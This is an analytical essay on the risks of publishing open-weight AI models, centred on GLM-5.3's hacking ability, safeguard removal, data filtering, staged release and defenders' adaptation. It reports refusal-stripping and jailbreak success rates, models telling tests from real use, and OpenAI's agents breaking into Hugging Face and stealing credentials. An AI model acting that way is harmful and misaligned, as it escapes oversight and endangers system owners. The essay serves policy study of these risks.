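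The evidence for biological weapons is less direct. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That doesn't show that the models would. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further, writing that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Benchmarks don't show whether a novice with such a model could do the laboratory work.

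### Whether anyone can recall a copy or keep its safeguards on

Most people download models from a few well-known sites or use them through a hosting company, and these sites and companies can make a published model harder to get by removing it. Removal matters most for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. But as Casper and colleagues point out, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

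Licences are not much help either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A company can sue a known customer who breaks its terms, but it may never learn who is running a downloaded model.

Z.ai added safeguards to GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks while still helping with legitimate security work. The screening and monitoring systems are outside the weights, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. The trained refusals are in the weights, but people can remove them. Kumari reports that Anthropic made a modified version whose refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests. The modified version did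 about as well as the original on general science. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the release.

Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is not conclusive, because Anthropic knows its own safeguards well and people who attack closed models use many other techniques, some of which worked in Gray Swan's contest.

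The fourth step is that malicious users won't install a safer version, but they may do so if it is more capable, and its safeguards might be harder to remove. They can still keep the old model for anything the new one refuses to do, so the objection is weakest where a developer can keep the dangerous ability out of the weights from the start.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to do this by filtering the training data. If a model never reads the documents that explain how to make a weapon, it has no such knowledge to reveal when someone removes its refusals. Bengio and colleagues call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out after release. The main options compare as follows:

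| Safeguard | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The deployer can leave them out |
| Monitoring by the developer | It ends, because requests no longer go through the developer |
| Trained refusals | They remain until someone removes them, which is relatively easy |
| Removal of knowledge after training | It lasts until someone trains the knowledge back in |
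| Filtered training data | The knowledge stays missing unless someone supplies it |

The best results so far are in biology. Casper and colleagues report that two groups greatly reduced what their models knew about dangerous biology by filtering the data for the first and longest stage of training. One group, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), filtered the data in several stages, which took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. At that rate, filtering would cost less than $16,000 for the medium-sized model in the earlier example, which cost about $1.6 million to train. But the group's filter also removed many harmless documents.

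Eric Wallace and colleagues (2025) found one version of data filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why filtering failed there and worked elsewhere, because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. Publishing the filtering method would help outsiders more than publishing the weights, because they could check which documents a filter misses, and the developer could use their corrections for the next model.

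Casper and colleagues infer from the studies so far that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics. It also does little to change simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. This makes sense if a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text but needs particular documents to learn a technical subject. But models can sometimes combine harmless facts into knowledge that no single document contained, and it is unclear how often a dangerous ability could arise this way.

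Filtering is much less promising for hacking, the ability at issue with GLM-5.3, because a model learns to find vulnerabilities from the same material that teaches it to write and repair code.

Even in biology, filtering can't stop someone who already has the knowledge from giving it to the model, or someone willing to train the model further from adding it that way. It does stop the model from supplying that knowledge to someone who lacks it, which may be enough to protect against novices.

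### Making safeguards hard to remove

Another approach is tamper resistance, training a model so that later changes to its weights don't remove its safeguards or restore missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them too much trouble.

Safeguards that take an expert several weeks to remove would stop nearly all casual users if each user had to remove them separately. But one expert can do the work and publish the result. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

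Linus's law therefore works against the safeguards, because if enough people try to remove them, at least one will probably succeed. A tamper-resistant model has to withstand the most skilled person who is willing to share a modified copy, and a test by a small team may be weak evidence that it can. Tamper resistance could still help if removing the safeguards also damaged the model, or if it was so expensive that nobody would give the result away.

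Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning models for innocent purposes made them less safe, and standard tests often missed the change. Many people who fine-tune models this way want the safeguards and would want to know about the defect, so outside testers can help them.

Amodei thinks there may be promising ways to make open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training strategies. If such methods work, they will make future models safer, but people who already have GLM-5.3 can keep it as it is.

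### How much a release adds

Supporters of open release reply, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that critics should judge a release by its marginal risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack. 50 of them could do it with existing tools, and 80 could with a new open model. The release then adds at most 30 capable attackers, even if all 80 use the model.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) gives this reply some support in the case of hacking. It reports that researchers working without advanced models can already find many of the bugs those models find, and that the security company Aisle claims its own AI system beats Anthropic's Mythos in several tests. But most people are not security researchers, and an attacker can't necessarily use Aisle's system. The reply needs evidence about people who want to cause harm but currently lack the skill.

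Uplift studies can provide such evidence by comparing the results of participants who are given the model with those of participants who can use only existing tools. Anthropic's $20.40 experiment was not an uplift study. The person who spent 20 minutes on it was a researcher at an AI company, so it shows that the model can save an expert a lot of time, but not how far a beginner would get.

The comparison also has to include benefits. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues open-source maintainers and small security teams should have tools as strong as those Anthropic offers selected defenders. If GLM-5.3 gives these maintainers and teams something valuable that they couldn't get before, it may well do the same for small criminal groups. An advocate who claims large benefits and a negligible marginal risk has to explain why attackers already had an equivalent tool when defenders didn't.

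Marginal risk is also measured afresh for each release. If five developers each publish a slightly better model, and each model adds six capable attackers, the total is 30 more attackers. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one developer's decision, but a government setting a rule for all of them should look at the total.

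### Misuse, theft and copying of closed models

Closed models aren't safe from misuse either. The *International AI Safety Report* says that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and groups associated with governments are using AI tools to help with their cyber operations. In CAISI's earlier tests, closed American models sometimes complied with malicious requests. Verified customers can also lie about their intentions.

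A company that discovers such misuse can close the account or strengthen its filters, so the misuse is easier to stop than with an open model. To show that closed release has no advantage, supporters of open weights would need evidence of how much harm people do before the company notices and how easily they return under another name. That evidence would have to come largely from the companies, because outsiders can't see customers' requests.

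Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, and, as with an open model, the developer couldn't get the copies back. But a thief might keep the model private, whereas publication gives everyone access immediately. How much the possibility of theft weakens the case for closed models depends on how likely it is and what thieves do with the weights. If a company's security is so poor that several hostile governments already have its model, keeping it from the public protects mainly against less capable attackers, which may still be worthwhile because there are many more of them.

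A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing it, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Amodei says large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, although he doesn't think it lets them catch up completely. If he is right, a company that keeps its weights private may still help others build open models with similar abilities, and keeping the weights private will prevent less harm than it appears to.

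### If someone else would publish a similar model

The last reply is that withholding a model only delays the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. One of the two was GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly put its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

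These figures show how soon an open model catches up with a closed one. But a closed model with vetted customers doesn't give attackers the same opportunities as an open one. To excuse the release of GLM-5.3, one would have to show that another developer was about to publish an equally capable model that people could use without restrictions. On one of Anthropic's benchmarks, where a model has to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, according to Tom's Hardware. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other popular open-weight models, succeeded in none. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few successes, but these results don't suggest that an equivalent open model was already available.

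Even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic says that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months between its announcement of Mythos Preview and its report on GLM-5.3, though finding them was faster than fixing them. A delay may help less in biology. Amodei worries that attackers could quickly use a sufficiently capable model, while defending a population against a pandemic would take years at best. A four-month delay would then cover only a small part of the time defenders need.

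So this reply is strongest where defence is slow, which is also where a release could do the most damage. If one developer's restraint achieves little because another will publish anyway, that is an argument for rules that bind both. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company considers a kind of model too dangerous to release, another can still publish it freely after very little testing. Amodei proposes international testing. If governments can't agree on it, a cautious developer may gain only a few months by holding back, and whether that is worth losing the benefits of openness depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

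### Testing and staged access before release

The objection concerns dangers that people discover after release. Developers can partly address this objection by letting outsiders look for such dangers first. In a staged release, the developer offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and publishes the weights only later, if at all. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the main safety measures for open models because the developer can still change its plans.

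OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after testing a deliberately retrained version of it. Outsiders can now check OpenAI's judgement on the actual weights, which they couldn't do with a closed model. But if they found a serious danger that OpenAI had missed, it would be too late to withhold the model.

Tests can also overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Irregular's results show that memorised code can make a model look more capable than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The same test is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can withdraw if the test proves wrong.

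Z.ai's two-week delay was a short staged release that gave selected security partners access before the public could download the weights. One expert quoted by Baptista and Chen saw its precautions as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. But CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the delay was due to end, Anthropic published its own after a month, and Irregular published its results after two months. Some evaluators might have finished sooner with earlier access, but these dates suggest that careful outside testing takes longer than Z.ai allowed.

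More time might not have changed the decision. Z.ai already knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, and it used the delay to strengthen safeguards that others removed within days of the release. Staged access protects the public only if the developer is prepared to stop at an early stage. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose basing a model's degree of openness on credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks. Under such a rule, Z.ai might have continued to offer GLM-5.3 through its own service and given the weights only to defenders it had vetted.

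This would preserve much of the outside scrutiny, although Z.ai could exclude its critics, as can any developer that decides who gets access. It would help if an outside body chose some of the researchers, and if the developer had a fixed date on which it must either publish the weights or explain why not.

Discovering a dangerous capability can keep a model from people who would misuse it only if the discovery comes before release. A delay of some months matters relatively little for defects, because outsiders can still find them after release and deployers will still want them fixed. It therefore makes sense to give outsiders the best access before release, including to versions without safeguards, even though fewer people can take part. Most developers currently give outsiders better access after release than before it, so the largest number of people start examining an open model when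 its developer can no longer control it.

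## Whether defences outside the model can take the place of a patch

Nobody can remove the hacking skill from the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded, but programmers can still fix the software those copies might be used to attack. Supporters of open release can therefore accept that a dangerous capability is permanent and argue that people should repair its targets instead. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly people can change whatever the model threatens and how much time they have.

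### When publication helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It released the model in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling the maker of a program about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. The developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news, defended publishing it by arguing that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy gives poor protection.

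*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether such arguments hold outside computer security. It considers only deliberate misuse and sets aside the wider benefits of open science.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from each other. It also helps them less if they can't use it, perhaps because they don't understand it or lack the equipment and skills. The people who gain most are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights brings more people into this zone, because they no longer need the money to train the model.

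Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, so that many small releases don't add up to a large one.

Defenders also gain less if they would have had the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. But their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to spread.

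Software vulnerabilities do well on nearly all of these. Attackers can often find them without help, so secrecy protects little. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet. (The history of Log4j suggests that Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about that last step.)

They contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing flaws was normal in his own field, computer security. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

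Shevlane and Dafoe expected much misuse of AI to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no one can patch. Software might detect the fake, but it would have to listen to people's calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities would.

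They wrote this before language models could find serious vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 can be used to attack software, which by their criteria is the easiest kind of target to repair, and defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws. Their doubts therefore apply less to hacking than to voice fraud. Releasing such a model is still different from disclosing a vulnerability, because one patch can remove a disclosed flaw, while the model can help people find thousands of flaws that the maintainers don't know about.

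### Adaptation and the time to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for changes outside the model that reduce the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. The paper describes harm as a chain of five steps in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Trained refusals and restricted access act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the last three.

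Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its employees' contact details private (avoidance). It can warn staff about suspicious emails and let only a few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy). A patch is only one kind of defence, so adaptation may help even where patching fails. A hospital with good backups, for instance, can recover from an attack on a computer it never updated.

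Bernardi and colleagues think society will need to adapt because restrictions on models will get harder to maintain. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology can't help a virologist. With enough adaptation, society could have more of the benefits of open models with less of the harm. However, Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and don't claim that any would work.

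In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but doubts that governments can indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. The first model with a given ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a few years later a laptop may be enough. Controls would have to cover more people every year, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can track.

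Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. She would have defenders use this time to prepare, since they know what is coming. In cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

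Toner still values the current practice of keeping the strongest models private for months or years, because it lengthens the buffer. She also warns that adaptation may fail if the buffer is too short, if critical infrastructure is too hard to change, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that everyone already has much better at hacking.

### How long the head start lasts

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference in their scores was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

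*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that open models lag closed ones by almost twice as long as the public benchmarks indicate. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host open models and run them badly.

The gap of four to seven months in hacking ability that AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 combines two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the head start seems to have shrunk. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so the results are weak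 evidence of how open or closed models would do against a well-guarded target.

AISI also found that open models were cheaper. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate, from October, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking skill. The American government's evaluators had put it about four months behind, so four to seven months is still a reasonable range.

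An average may not show sudden jumps. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out in July, on a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in Chrome. It scored above GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on this benchmark in Anthropic's tests.

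Z.ai did this by training GLM-5.2 further, without a new base model. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the score on this benchmark rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and skill could in principle have done the same without telling anyone, which is close to the surprise that Toner feared.

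### How much software defenders could fix in time

As an illustration, suppose that a closed model gains a new hacking skill in month 0 and that an open-weight model has the same skill in month 4 or month 7. Defenders use the closed model to find the vulnerabilities within its reach. They find them at a steady rate and will have found them all by month 10. Maintainers release a fix *m* months after each discovery, and the share of copies without that fix then halves every *h* months. By month *T*, the share of vulnerable copies that have become safe, averaged over all the vulnerabilities, is

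(1/10) × [(*T* − *m*) − (*h*/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−(*T* − *m*)/*h*))].

| Time to release a fix | Time for half the copies to install it | Safe by month 4 | Safe by month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 23% | 53% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 5% | 17% |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 5% | 33% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1% | 8% |

I chose these numbers only to show how the delays combine.

The first row resembles a browser that updates itself, and the second is closer to Log4j. By month 4, two extra months spent writing fixes do as much damage as very slow installation. The slower rows are probably more realistic for most open-source projects, because few of the flaws Anthropic reported had a visible fix. Assuming steady halving also favours defenders, because the share of vulnerable Log4j downloads eventually stopped falling.

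Publishing the weights in month 0 would let many more defenders help, but attackers would have the skill from the start. With the fastest fixes, a vulnerable copy would then be exposed for 6.7 months on average if defenders found flaws no faster than before. A four-month head start for defenders would reduce this to 3.0 months, and a seven-month head start to 1.1. To match the four-month head start, immediate publication would have to make defenders about four times as fast at finding flaws. It could never match the seven-month head start, because releasing and installing a fix takes 1.7 months on average even if defenders find every flaw immediately.

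So the reply that society can adapt supports publishing a model after a delay better than publishing it immediately. Defenders get a head start only because the most capable models are closed at first. The calculation assumes that no attacker can use the closed model and that its developer gives access to the right defenders, since a maintainer without access gets no head start.

### What defenders have done with the time

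Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had nearly five months between its announcement and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they clearly used some of that time. According to Epoch AI, notable organisations published about 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks that models can find and fix the flaws in time and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

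Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the 271 fixes made with Mythos Preview's help, is more optimistic about the long run. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover but the model can't. If finding flaws comes to take little work for everyone, defenders can look for all of them themselves, and attackers will gain less from months of searching.

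Six months later, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox. The researchers told the model which version to attack and let it read the public changes to the code since that version (*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, 2026). The model worked out which changes were security fixes and built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a web page. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and costing roughly $1,000 each time.

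Each attack also had to escape the sandbox, the part of the browser that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, repeatedly found an unpublished vulnerability for this step. Mozilla closed it on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Mozilla's team had already fixed hundreds of flaws with a stronger model but had missed this one.

The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. That doesn't prove Chrome is safe, and a better model may succeed. But the same model pursued the same aim against two browsers with very different results, so the quality of the target's defences still matters a great deal. Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

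There is less evidence about small open models, which matter because more people can run them. The best example so far is Anthropic's $20.40 experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash. That model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it is small only compared with the full model. Because the experiment started from two known flaws, it doesn't show that the model could discover the ones Mythos Preview found.

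My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai, working with Chinese security teams, claims to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with Mythos Preview's findings. Only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, two weeks before it planned to release the weights. If most of the others were still unpatched when the weights came out, people who downloaded the model could use it to search for the same flaws.

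### Why biology is harder

The timing is much worse in biology. Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest new vaccines ever developed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and it took most of another year for half the world's people to receive a dose. Suppose an open-weight model could help a novice make a dangerous virus seven months after a closed model first could. A vaccine developed as quickly as those for Covid-19 would not yet have reached the general population, even if its developers had known from the first day which virus to expect.

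Defenders probably wouldn't know which virus to develop a vaccine against, because an attacker might choose any of many, whereas a programmer can fix a particular software flaw before anyone attacks it. Even a known virus may have no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still none against HIV. Vaccines also can't be sent out over the internet as software patches can. Somebody has to manufacture each dose, deliver it and persuade a person to take it. Knowing how to make a virus also helps defenders less than knowing about a software flaw does, because most of the work of developing a vaccine remains to be done.

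Other defences could be ready sooner. Toner, who says she is not an expert, lists some as examples rather than recommendations: stockpiling protective equipment, improving the detection of outbreaks, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Masks and detection don't require anyone to predict the exact virus. Companies that make DNA can check orders with software, and introducing it would presumably be much faster than introducing a vaccine.

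But if 95% of DNA suppliers check their orders, an attacker can still look for one that doesn't. Patching doesn't have this weakness, because a patched computer is safe from that flaw even if 5% of computers remain unpatched. The last few suppliers therefore matter much more than the last few computers.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. If open-weight models were only about four months behind in this area too, they would have caught up around the end of that year, long before anyone could have built the defences she lists. They may not have caught up that quickly, since AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, and some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data. Still, a delay long enough for a browser maker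 to fix hundreds of flaws leaves very little time to develop a vaccine. For biology, society will have to rely more on keeping the knowledge out of open models, or on much longer delays.

### Defenders who need a model of their own

One case suggests that defenders can't always rely on closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by using a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines. They then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a record of more than 17,000 events.

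Hugging Face first sent the records to closed models through their developers' services. The records contained real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

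Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an emergency. This advice is sensible, and it is an argument for having good open-weight models. But the company adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

It also doesn't show that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do. OpenAI's agents didn't need a public model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also interested criminals, with hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks.

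Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who calls Delangue's argument overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice and few hospitals have either.

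Vetted access might also have solved part of the problem. If Hugging Face had registered beforehand for one of the less restricted models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to defenders, that model might have accepted the records. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the records to another company, unless that company had let it run the model on Hugging Face's own machines.

Hugging Face needed a model that would read records of an attack, which takes less skill than building new exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough, although CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 failed every task on one of Anthropic's tests of exploit-building, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in a few. Defenders could therefore have had an open model for this kind of work even if no one had published GLM-5.3.
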